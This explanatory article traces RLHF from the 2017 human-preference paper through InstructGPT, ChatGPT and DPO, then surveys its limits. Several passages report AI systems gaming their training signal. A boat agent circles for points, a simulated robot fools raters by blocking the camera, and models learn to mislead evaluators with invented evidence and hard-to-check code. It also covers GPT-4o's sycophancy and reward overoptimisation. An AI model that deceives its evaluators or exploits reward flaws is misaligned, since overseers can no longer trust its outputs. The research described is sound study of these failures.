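# Learning Reward Models from Human Comparisons: The 2017 Bet That Became RLHF

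## What was the 2017 bet, and how does the method work?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system towards a goal that people can recognise but cannot write down as a formula. People compare samples of the system's behaviour and pick the one they prefer. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the system then trains to earn high scores from it. Versions of the idea existed by 2012. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) scaled it up to the neural networks of the day, using simulated robots and Atari games. Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei did the work at OpenAI, with Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. OpenAI later applied the same method to language models, including ChatGPT.

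### Why rewards are hard to write

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by trial and error. At each step the system receives an observation, such as the last few frames of a video game, and takes an action, such as moving a paddle. The policy, here a neural network, is the rule that turns observations into actions. After each action the environment returns a number, the reward, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward. The reward function, the code that produces this number, therefore determines what the system learns to do, even if its author intended something else.

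The reward code for chess is short, because a script can check for checkmate across millions of games. Christiano and colleagues contrast this with a robot that should clean a table. The robot's reward has to be computed from its sensors, and there is no obvious way to calculate from camera pixels and joint angles whether the table is clean. A programmer could use a rough substitute, such as penalizing visible crumbs, but the robot might then get the maximum reward by sweeping them onto the floor.

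Amodei described a real case in a July 2017 podcast interview with Wiblin (2017), *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*. A boat-racing game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the agent found a small lagoon full of targets and circled there without finishing the race. He thought more careful coding would not solve the problem. A goal like "hold a good conversation" involves a lot of detail. A simple reward function leaves most of it out, and one long enough to include it will probably contain mistakes.

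A person can also convey a goal by demonstrating the task, and the machine either copies the demonstration or infers a reward from it. This fails when people cannot perform the task, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a body nothing like a human's.

### The bet

Christiano dates his starting point to 2015. He thought the simplest plausible strategies for alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want) have people rate an AI's actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, then train the AI to favour the actions rated highly. He expected simple versions of this to run into trouble, since consequences are hard to evaluate and a system might behave well until it could do serious damage. But the remedies he had in mind also needed a machine to learn from expensive human judgements. Before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers he spoke to, and many of those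 working on alignment, thought even learning from these judgements was too expensive to be practical, so they took little interest in what might go wrong afterwards. The bet was that the cost would fall enough for work on the harder problems to begin.

Christiano gave this account years later, but his earlier writing supports it. Arbital's *Efficient feedback*, an essay he wrote before the project, treats the expense of human feedback as a serious obstacle to research on controlling AI. It proposes training an evaluator to predict people's ratings while the main system learns from the evaluator. It also suggests spending human attention on the most informative cases, and possibly asking for comparisons instead of scores, because a scale of scores would need constant adjustment as the system improved. The 2017 algorithm uses all of these ideas.

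When Christiano started full-time at OpenAI in 2017, he considered doing the project with synthetic feedback, where a program makes the comparisons. That would have been enough to show that an agent could learn from a practical number of judgements. Amodei, his manager, convinced him that going straight to human feedback would be more compelling. The finished paper includes experiments with both kinds of feedback.

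Amodei had his own reasons for the work. According to *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), a summary of a talk with him that July, he divided intelligence into making predictions, acting on them, and having complex goals. He thought research had focused mostly on the first two, and that if they advanced too far beyond the third, people might build very powerful AI with little practice at specifying what it should do. He also had to win over the many colleagues at OpenAI who doubted that anyone could do concrete safety work yet. He told Wiblin that some of them saw the new paper as ordinary machine learning, and he acknowledged that they might turn out to be right.

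### The training loop

The method runs three processes at the same time. In one, the policy acts in its environment, and a standard RL algorithm updates it using the reward model's predictions instead of a game score. Christiano and colleagues used policy-gradient algorithms, which make actions more likely when they lead to higher reward, because these algorithms work fairly well when the reward keeps changing.

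In a second process, software cuts clips of one to two seconds from the policy's behaviour and shows a person two at a time. The person answers left, right, tie or "can't tell", taking three to five seconds on average. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the software discards "can't tell" answers. The third process refits the reward model to the comparisons collected so far. The three processes run asynchronously, so new behaviour the policy learns soon appears in the clips, and the person's judgements of it are used to update the reward model.

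Contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm supplied most of the labels. Their instructions were to choose the clip "in which better things happen", with a line or two on what "better" meant. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the first priority was moving its central joint to the right, and the joint's height broke ties. So someone still had to specify the goal, but they did it in plain English and left a person to apply it.

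### From choices to a reward

The reward model gives a number, $\hat r$, to every time step, though nobody ever labels a single step. Adding these numbers over a clip gives the clip's total, $R$. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that works much like Elo ratings in chess, turns the difference between two totals into the probability that a person prefers clip 1:

$$\hat P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}$$

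Training looks for the reward model that makes the recorded choices most probable, which means minimising the cross-entropy loss over all the comparisons:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \left[\mu_1 \log \hat P(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \log \hat P(2 \succ 1)\right]$$

Here $\mu_1$ is 1 if the person chose clip 1 and 0 if they chose clip 2, $\mu_2$ is the reverse, and both are ½ for a tie.

Suppose the reward totals $R_1$ and $R_2$ are 3 and 2. The predicted preference for the first clip is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%. If the person agrees, the loss is $-\log 0.73$, about 0.31. If the person picks the other clip, it is $-\log 0.27$, about 1.31. A worse prediction also produces a larger correction. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap $R_1-R_2$ is $\hat P(1 \succ 2)-\mu_1$, which is $-0.27$ if the person agrees and $0.73$ if the person disagrees. Training therefore widens the gap slightly after agreement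 and narrows it more strongly after disagreement. Over thousands of comparisons, steps that often appear in preferred clips get high rewards.

People also press the wrong key, even when the right answer is obvious. The method therefore assumes that each answer has a 10% chance of being random. In the example, this lowers the prediction from 73% to about 71% (0.9 × 0.73 + 0.05). The assumption matters more when the gap is large. With a gap of 10, the plain formula makes a contrary answer almost impossible, so one slip produces a loss of 10. With the 10% assumption, every answer has a predicted probability of at least 5%, so the loss cannot exceed about 3.

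The comparisons cannot determine the reward's zero point, because adding the same constant to the reward at every step raises both totals equally and leaves every prediction unchanged. The authors shifted the rewards to average zero and fixed their spread before passing them to the policy.

They also trained several reward models at once, usually three, each on a different random resample of the comparisons, and averaged the results. To choose which comparisons to request, the software drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and showed the person those on which the models disagreed most. This selection method did not clearly improve results. In their own tests, it made some tasks worse, and *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up by some of the same people, found it no better than picking pairs at random.

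A deeper doubt is whether people judge a clip by the total reward inside it, as the formula assumes. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) compares clips of two cars near a brick wall. One car is speeding towards the wall but has not hit it yet, and the other escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total because only the scrape is penalised, yet most people would presumably prefer the second. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret, meaning how far each action falls short of the best one available. In their grid-world experiment, regret predicted people's choices better than summed reward did, and it led to better policies.

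*Residual Reward Models* (2025), a small robotics study, reports a similar result. Its five volunteers could see each clip's true total on the screen, but in some ambiguous pairs most of them still preferred the clip with the lower total because the other looked clumsy or indirect. The 2017 contractors' choices may have matched the formula more closely than people's choices usually do, since they were instructed to judge only what they saw happen in the clip.

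Most existing work still relies on the summed-reward assumption, according to *SP3O* (2026), which also notes that judging by regret requires people to estimate how good each action was, and that they may not be able to do this in complicated settings. The summed-reward assumption may also do less damage than expected. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) cites results that, even when people judge by regret, a reward fitted with the 2017 formula leads to an equivalent best policy.

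### The experiments

The researchers chose tasks with a known true reward, which they hid from the agent and used afterwards to measure its performance. They blacked out the score on the Atari screens. They also removed the signals that an episode had ended, because a simulation that stops whenever the robot falls over reveals that falling is bad. For comparison, they ran ordinary RL with the true reward, and their own method with a synthetic judge that always chose the clip with more true reward.

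On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched ordinary RL. Human labels were between half as useful and just as useful as synthetic ones. On one task, with a four-legged robot called Ant, human labels worked clearly better than synthetic ones, apparently because the instructions told people to favour clips in which the robot stood upright. With 1,400 synthetic labels, the method slightly beat training on the true reward. The authors guess that the reward model had learned to give credit for behaviour that usually comes just before a reward, which makes learning easier.

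The method worked less smoothly on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human labels for each. With synthetic labels, it matched or came close to ordinary RL on BeamRider and Pong, reached that level more slowly on Seaquest and Qbert, and never reached it on Space Invaders and Breakout. Human labels usually worked about as well as synthetic ones or slightly worse. On Qbert, with human labels, the agent never learned to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. In *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement of the work, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote that the system failed to work at all on "a couple of games like Qbert and Breakout". That seems too harsh for Breakout, at least with synthetic labels, since the agent reached a score of 20 with them, and 50 when it had enough.

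In Enduro, a driving game, by contrast, the agent trained on human feedback beat the same RL algorithm running on the real score. An agent steering at random hardly ever overtakes another car, so ordinary RL gets little reward to learn from, whereas the human judges rewarded any progress towards overtaking. But when Ibarz and colleagues compared human and synthetic labels a year later, human labels did better in only one game, BeamRider. In several others, the judges' attempts to encourage the agent left it repeating fruitless behaviour.

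The method is meant for goals that have no score, and the authors tried three. Hopper learned to do backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. A two-legged robot learned to run on one leg from 800. In Enduro, about 1,300 comparisons taught the agent to drive level with other cars instead of passing them. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) adds that the backflipping robot had meanwhile built up about 70 hours of simulated experience. It also reports that OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand and got a less elegant flip, though the only evidence it gives for that judgement is a pair of animations.

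"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also tested the method with parts removed or changed. When people compared single frames instead of clips, the method needed many more comparisons to get the same result. On the robotics tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from numerical scores, probably because the size of the rewards varied so widely. The most informative change was to collect all the labels at the start. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to win them, so it rallied endlessly. The reward model had learned only part of the game from the early clips, and the policy exploited what it had not learned. These runs used synthetic labels, so human error did not cause the problem. Ibarz and colleagues saw the same problem when they froze a finished reward model and trained a fresh agent on it. In three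 of their nine games, the predicted reward rose sharply while the true score collapsed. They found no lasting cases of this when a judge kept labelling throughout training.

The method evidently works, but the exact height of any one human-feedback curve in the paper is less certain, because each comes from a single run, while the synthetic curves average three or five. One of the authors also did the labelling for two of the eight robotics tasks, and the authors trained all three of the new behaviours themselves. Single runs are a real worry in deep RL. Matthew Rahtz rebuilt the system independently over eight months, spending about $850 on computing, and described the work in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018). At one point Rahtz re-ran a simple task with settings that had worked before, and only one run in three succeeded. Rahtz still got the method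 working, with synthetic labels on Pong and human labels on the drive-level version of Enduro.

### What was new, and what remained open

Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag's *APRIL* (2012), which asked people to compare whole trajectories. That earlier line of work dealt with small problems, where the reward could be a weighted sum of features that a programmer had picked by hand. Because people compared short clips instead, the 2017 experiments gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times the human effort.

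The way of asking for comparisons came largely from *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012), in which an expert compared short runs of two policies. Both runs had to start from the same state, which is hard to arrange in a complex environment, and Christiano and colleagues note that the method was never tested on real people. A third forerunner, TAMER, learned a reward model from real people, but it used ratings instead of comparisons, required the person to watch the agent as it acted, and was applied to tasks that an agent can learn far more quickly than an Atari game.

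The advance in 2017 was therefore to use human feedback at scale for a manageable price. A day's training on an Atari game cost about $25 in rented computing. Five thousand labels took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage, and people looked at less than 1% of what the agent did. Since labour already cost about as much as computing, the authors argued that there was little to gain from reducing the number of labels further. These figures exclude the engineering, which was probably considerable, judging by Rahtz's eight months, but they show that human feedback was affordable, contrary to the objection Christiano had kept hearing.

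The experiments don't show whether the method would align a system more capable than the people judging it. The contractors could tell a good clip from a bad one after reading a few lines of instructions and, for the Atari games, playing for five minutes. OpenAI acknowledged that the algorithm can only be as good as the evaluator's sense of what looks correct, and had already seen a robot fool its evaluators. Amodei told Wiblin that "by no means does this solve all safety problems". Even Qbert, a game from 1982, may have been too hard for people to judge from clips less than two seconds long.

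## How did a method for simulated robots come to train chatbots?

Christiano had meant to move on to language almost immediately. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and it writes by doing so repeatedly. In mid-2017 Alec Radford, a colleague at OpenAI, helped him build a prototype on small LSTMs, an older type of model, but it did not look promising enough to scale up. Christiano had planned to have a working version in the first half of 2018, but it took until 2019.

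Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI around the time of the prototype, was even more convinced than Christiano that human feedback should be tested on language. He hoped to move on to debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. In 2018 he started a larger team to fine-tune language models, which means taking a model that has already learned from a huge body of text (pretraining) and training it further for some purpose. The team first had to build a lot of infrastructure because OpenAI was still developing GPT-2, the model they would use.

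### First attempts with GPT-2

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) gave GPT-2 excerpts from books and trained it to continue them in either a "positive and happy" or a "vividly descriptive" style. For each excerpt, a labeller picked the best of four continuations. Five thousand of these choices were enough to train a model whose text labellers preferred to the original model's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. The researchers had first tried ratings from 1 to 10, but the scores drifted as labellers got used to the changing model, much as Christiano had expected in his early essay on feedback.

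The method worked less well for summaries. After 60,000 labels, the model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labellers still preferred its summaries to human-written ones, by 96% to 4% on Reddit and 84% to 16% on news. They liked summaries from a trivial program, which copied the first three sentences of the source, slightly better than the model's.

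The instructions had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and a labeller in a hurry can check a copied sentence quickly. Two researchers chose the same Reddit summary about 60% of the time, but a researcher and a labeller agreed only about 40% of the time. Guessing would give 25%. The reward model had learned what the labellers rewarded, which was not quite what the researchers wanted. Copying did at least keep the summaries accurate. The researchers judged 29 out of 30 news summaries accurate, compared with 19 out of 30 from a model trained only to imitate human-written ones.

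A coding mistake showed how much else a reward model can learn. A bug reversed the sign of the reward, so GPT-2 trained towards whatever labellers liked least. Reversing the reward would normally produce gibberish, but the bug also reversed a second term in the code, so the text stayed fluent. Labellers had been told to mark down sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and only noticed the problem after training had finished.

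In these experiments on summaries, Ziegler and colleagues collected labels continuously during training, as in the 2017 method. The software was complicated, and they often discovered bad labelling only after it had affected the reward model. They therefore decided to collect labels in large batches in future.

### Better summaries

Irving later left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over the team. Its next paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), went back to Reddit posts with larger models, 64,832 comparisons and much closer contact with the labellers. The labellers now agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. People preferred summaries by a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to the posters' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only imitated the posters' summaries, the figure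 was 43%.

The larger model was imitating whatever Reddit users happened to write, so the experiment shows that training on human comparisons beats imitating ordinary writing. It did not test imitation of good writing, because the labelling had already taken thousands of hours and the team did not have the resources to collect an equal amount of high-quality summaries. The models trained on feedback also wrote longer summaries, which explains about a third of their advantage over the imitation models at the 6.7-billion-parameter size.

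The reward model also favoured longer summaries. When labellers improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time. The team also trained several policies harder and harder against an early reward model. The summaries improved at first and then got worse, until a higher score predicted that people would like a summary less.

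### Training InstructGPT

Christiano thought the method now looked ready for products, and some of his team began applying it to them. Ryan Lowe came to lead this group, which became a separate team. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021 to return to theory, and Leike, his co-author from 2017, took over Christiano's team. Lowe and Leike then led the project that produced InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

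OpenAI was by then selling access to GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. GPT-3 continued whatever text a customer typed in, but customers often wanted something else. When the researchers prompted it in French to write a story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece, it produced a list of similar writing assignments, while InstructGPT began writing the story.

The training had three steps and used about 40 contractors, whom OpenAI selected with a screening test. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts (the instructions or questions a user types), and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used no reward.

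For each of 33,000 prompts, a contractor then ranked four to nine answers written by the models. Ranking takes less reading time than comparing answers two at a time, since a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. The 6-billion-parameter reward model takes a prompt and a complete answer and returns a single number. As in 2017, training fits these scores to people's choices with the Bradley–Terry formula.

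In the last step, the supervised model wrote answers to 31,000 customer prompts, the reward model scored them, and an RL algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusted the policy to maximise this objective:

$$E_{(x,y)\sim \pi^{\text{RL}}}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,E_{x\sim \text{pretraining}}\left[\log \pi^{\text{RL}}(x)\right]$$

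In the first bracket, $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the policy's answer, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score. $E$ is an average, $\pi^{\text{RL}}$ is the policy in training, and $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$ is the supervised model it started from.

The term with $\beta$ penalizes the policy for drifting from the supervised model. It grows when the policy gives an answer a much higher probability than the supervised model would. If the policy makes each token of a 100-token answer twice as likely as the supervised model would, the logarithm of the ratio is 100 × log 2, or about 69. With OpenAI's setting of $\beta = 0.02$, the penalty is about 1.4. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the answer's reward outweighs this penalty only if the reward model predicts that people would prefer it at least 80% of the time to an answer with no penalty. When Ziegler and colleagues removed both this penalty and a bonus for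 varied output, their "happy" model produced strings like "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!", which its reward function scored highly.

In the term with $\gamma$, $x$ is a passage from GPT-3's original training text. The term rewards the policy for still predicting such passages well, so that it keeps what it learned in pretraining. OpenAI set $\gamma$ to 27.8.

### What had changed since 2017

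The 2017 robots had to learn to move from scratch, with human choices as their only guide. GPT-3 could already write stories and answer questions, so it only had to learn from the human labels which of its possible responses people wanted. This helps explain how rankings on 33,000 prompts could shape a system that covers so many tasks. InstructGPT also followed some instructions about code and some in other languages, though more than 96% of its fine-tuning data was in English.

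Labellers also judged complete answers instead of short clips, and the model received one reward at the end of each answer instead of one at every step. OpenAI used a single reward model, where the 2017 system averaged several, and discarded ties instead of splitting them evenly between the two options.

Gathering labels in batches risked the same problem that caused the endless Pong rallies in 2017. InstructGPT's reward model learned mostly from the supervised models' answers, and only some came from policies further along in training. The drift penalty partly replaces fresh labels by keeping the policy close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

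### Results and costs

Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the full GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 had a carefully chosen prompt. Other contractors, who had supplied none of the training data, had similar preferences.

The effect on truthfulness was smaller than OpenAI first announced. The March 2022 version of the paper says that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In the version published at the NeurIPS conference, Ouyang and colleagues wrote only "more often" and thanked two outside researchers for pointing out that the automatic scoring had exaggerated the gains. Human ratings showed a small but statistically significant improvement. On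 tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

InstructGPT produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language. Without that request there was no difference, and when the prompt asked for offensive text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3 because it had become better at following instructions, including bad ones. During training, the contractors had put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3 on tests for social bias.

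Fine-tuning also made the model worse at some standard tests. These are the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models, out of 100, when the prompt contains no worked examples:

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised only | RL without pretraining text | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| SQuAD v2 (reading comprehension) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
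| French to English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag (picking a plausible continuation) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

Mixing in pretraining text reversed most of the performance loss from RL. DROP was the exception, but the supervised model had already lost nearly as much there, so most of that loss did not come from RL. With a few worked examples in the prompt, InstructGPT came within two points of GPT-3 on DROP.

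All this took far less computing than pretraining GPT-3, which used 3,640 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a million billion operations per second. The largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% as much, and the supervised model took 4.9. These figures don't include the contractors' pay.

### How much did reinforcement learning add?

Much of the later argument about whether RLHF sped up AI depends on how far supervised fine-tuning would have got by itself. In direct comparisons, people preferred the largest InstructGPT to the supervised-only model of the same size 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues chose that baseline carefully, using the version of the supervised model that their reward model scored highest.

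But the two models had not learned from the same human data. Contractors had made up about 11,300 of the roughly 12,700 prompts with example answers, often as variations on a single instruction, and only 1,430 came from customers. The reward model learned from more than 26,000 customer prompts, and the evaluation also used customer prompts. Some of the 73% may therefore reflect more human judgement on more relevant prompts. The experiment cannot separate this from the benefit of RL, because nobody trained a supervised model on a comparable amount of human work.

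In the interview *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, discussed with Patel whether outsiders could have built it by fine-tuning OpenAI's models. He thought one round of training on human-written answers would not have been enough, since even a capable model has difficulty matching text that people wrote. Several rounds, in which people edit the model's own answers and the model trains on the edited versions, could have come "pretty close", though he said this would have taken real work. He noted that this procedure is already a bit like RL, because the model learns from corrections to its own attempts. His estimate is an informed guess about a better supervised method than the one in the InstructGPT comparison, so it is compatible with the 73% figure.

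### From InstructGPT to ChatGPT

ChatGPT grew out of a separate project. Schulman had worked on WebGPT, which answered questions using a web browser. People who ask questions want to ask follow-ups, so the next version was a chatbot. His team built it on GPT-3.5, which had finished training in early 2022. Interest in the chatbot faded for a while after OpenAI trained GPT-4 that August and fine-tuned it with the InstructGPT methods. The team later combined the instruction and chat data and trained with RL, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

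Schulman thought conversation had made the labellers' job easier because people have an intuitive idea of how a helpful robot should behave, whereas completing a text "in a nice or helpful way" is a vague task. A small amount of data could then have a large effect. Early versions of the model produced false claims of having sent an email or called a car, and about 30 examples of responses explaining that it could not do such things fixed most of these errors.

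### What is left of the 2017 design

Companies now call everything after pretraining "post-training", and it has become a much bigger part of the work. When Schulman was interviewed in 2024, GPT-4 scored about 100 Elo points higher than at its release, meaning people would prefer the newer version's answers about 64% of the time. He attributed most of the gain to post-training, including better data and repeated rounds of deployment and data collection.

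Human comparisons are still part of it, but the separate reward model has become optional. Ziegler and colleagues had already written down the ideal solution to the problem of maximising a reward with a drift penalty. Leaving out the pretraining term, the best policy takes the starting model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Turned around, this gives the reward in terms of the policy:

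$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}+c(x)$$

The unknown $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one score from another. The formula then predicts people's choices from only the policy and its starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses this formula to fit the policy to the comparisons without a reward model or RL. It keeps the 2017 method's assumption about how people choose. Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that methods of this kind can still overoptimise.

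In 2022 Anthropic, which Amodei co-founded after leaving OpenAI, used a language model instead of people to compare responses for harmfulness, guided by a list of written principles. People still judged helpfulness.

The larger change is the return of rewards that a program can check. A script can test whether a mathematical answer is right or code runs correctly, just as it can check for checkmate, and according to Lambert, post-training now generally includes such rewards. He adds that training on preferences alone also improves mathematics and coding. There is still no good reward function for a chatbot's conversation in general, so developers continue to rely on a model of what people prefer.

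## What can human comparisons not teach, and what was meant to come next?

A reward model can only learn what people's choices reveal, and people often miss things or disagree. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) surveyed more than 250 papers and sorted the problems with RLHF by whether they arise in the human feedback, the reward model or the policy. They also separated "tractable" problems, which better RLHF could fix, from "fundamental" ones, which need something other than RLHF.

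"Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" classifies 13 of 23 problems as tractable. It acknowledges that the distinction is not sharp, since it counts raters' careless mistakes as tractable although nobody can eliminate them entirely. But it classifies four of the five problems with the reward model as fundamental, so more careful work by raters would not be enough.

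### When people cannot judge the work

Some failures happen because the rater can't see enough. In 2017 OpenAI used human feedback to train a simulated robot to grasp objects, and the robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on a flat screen. Casper and colleagues call this kind of problem tractable, and OpenAI fixed it by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth.

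Other tasks are too hard for raters to judge even when they can see everything. In one experiment that Casper and colleagues cite, people checking AI-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with no time limit. Because the reward model learns from raters' approval, it doesn't penalize the policy for errors they miss, and it rewards habits that hide errors.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training produces such habits. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models. One read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs. Raters had three minutes to check an answer or ten to check a program, and earned more when they were right.

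| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model from chatbot users' choices | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

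Correctness barely improved in any of the three. In the first, raters ended up doing worse than chance. The question-answering model had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence, and the programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the sort of tests raters write. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity to find deliberately planted flaws almost perfectly, but it did no better than chance on the flaws in these models.

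Three minutes is not enough to read a passage of that length properly, so the raters had to rely on the model's argument. They would presumably have done better with more time. The programming reward also came from a script that imitated raters, because there were too few human evaluations to train a reward model. But hurried raters are common in real projects. Companies often pay raters per example, which gives them a reason to rush.

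A related failure reached the public on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter people. The model also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In an explanation quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened its main reward signal.

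Some testers had found the model slightly "off", but *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news analysis, reports that good results in A/B tests, which compare versions on real users, persuaded OpenAI to launch it. Two years earlier, Casper and colleagues had warned that developers usually check a reward model by asking whether people approve of the resulting policy. The reward model was also trained on people's approval, so the check tends to fail when the training does. But a thumbs-up is a cruder signal than a contractor's comparison, and the episode is better evidence against optimising for users' immediate reactions than against careful labelling.

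### When raters disagree

In three large projects, raters agreed with each other or with the researchers 63% to 77% of the time. Random guessing between two options would produce 50% agreement. Some of the disagreement comes from carelessness and some reflects real differences in what people want, but the Bradley–Terry model treats all of it as noise around a single score.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A and 40% prefer B. The formula fits a reward gap of $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41, and a policy that only maximises reward will always give A. InstructGPT's drift penalty softens this, but with $\beta = 0.02$ the ideal policy still multiplies the starting model's odds of A over B by $e^{0.405/0.02}$, or about 600 million. Real training stops well short of that, but it pushes in the same direction, and the minority's preference tends to disappear.

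Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one option to another. Casper and colleagues imagine an action A that a rater always values at 1, and an action B that the rater values at 10 in 40% of cases and overlooks in the rest. A wins 60% of the comparisons, but B is worth more on average, at 4, even if the overlooked cases are worth nothing.

The majority also depends on who the raters are. About half of InstructGPT's contractors were Filipino or Bangladeshi, about half were between 25 and 34, and OpenAI selected them partly for agreeing with its researchers. Developers can model several groups of raters separately, or tune a model to each user. Casper and colleagues think this would help, but they also think no algorithm can align one system with groups whose views conflict. They suggest studying RLHF as a voting procedure, since people often accept a democratic decision they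 voted against.

Progress on this problem has been less visible than on the others. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that with 500 million weekly users, "a single default can't capture every preference". Personal settings may solve part of this, but a model tuned to please each user could easily become sycophantic again.

### Overoptimisation

Stiennon and colleagues had already seen summaries get worse as their reward scores rose. Measuring this effect carefully takes a huge number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced people with InstructGPT's reward model. They treated this "gold" model's scores as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of them. They then trained policies against the smaller models and scored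 the results with the gold one.

They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by $d$, the square root of the average log-ratio in InstructGPT's drift penalty. For RL, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects how much real quality the policy gains as it moves, and $\beta$ reflects how quickly it loses quality by exploiting the reward model's mistakes. (This $\beta$ is not the penalty setting.) The formula peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where its slope is zero. According to the formula, the policy is back to its starting quality at about 2.7 times that distance, while the small reward model still scores it highly.

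The researchers also tried a simpler method, best-of-$n$, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. With this method, the gold score followed $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, which peaks at $\alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. They chose this formula using runs with up to 1,000 answers, and it held when they tested it with 60,000.

Independent, normally distributed error in the reward model would not explain the fall. If the error varies as much as true quality does, choosing answers with higher scores brings half the real improvement that the scores suggest, but it doesn't make the answers worse on average. So either some of the errors are much larger than a normal distribution would produce, or the policy is producing answers that the reward model systematically overrates.

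Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced overoptimisation, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did barely better than chance. A larger policy did not overoptimise more than a smaller one. The drift penalty did not improve real quality at a given distance from the starting policy and worked much like stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

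The gold judge is itself a reward model, so the experiment doesn't measure the mistakes that people make. If InstructGPT's contractors had approved of a convincing wrong answer, the gold judge would probably have given it a high score too. The results therefore understate the problem for tasks that people judge badly.

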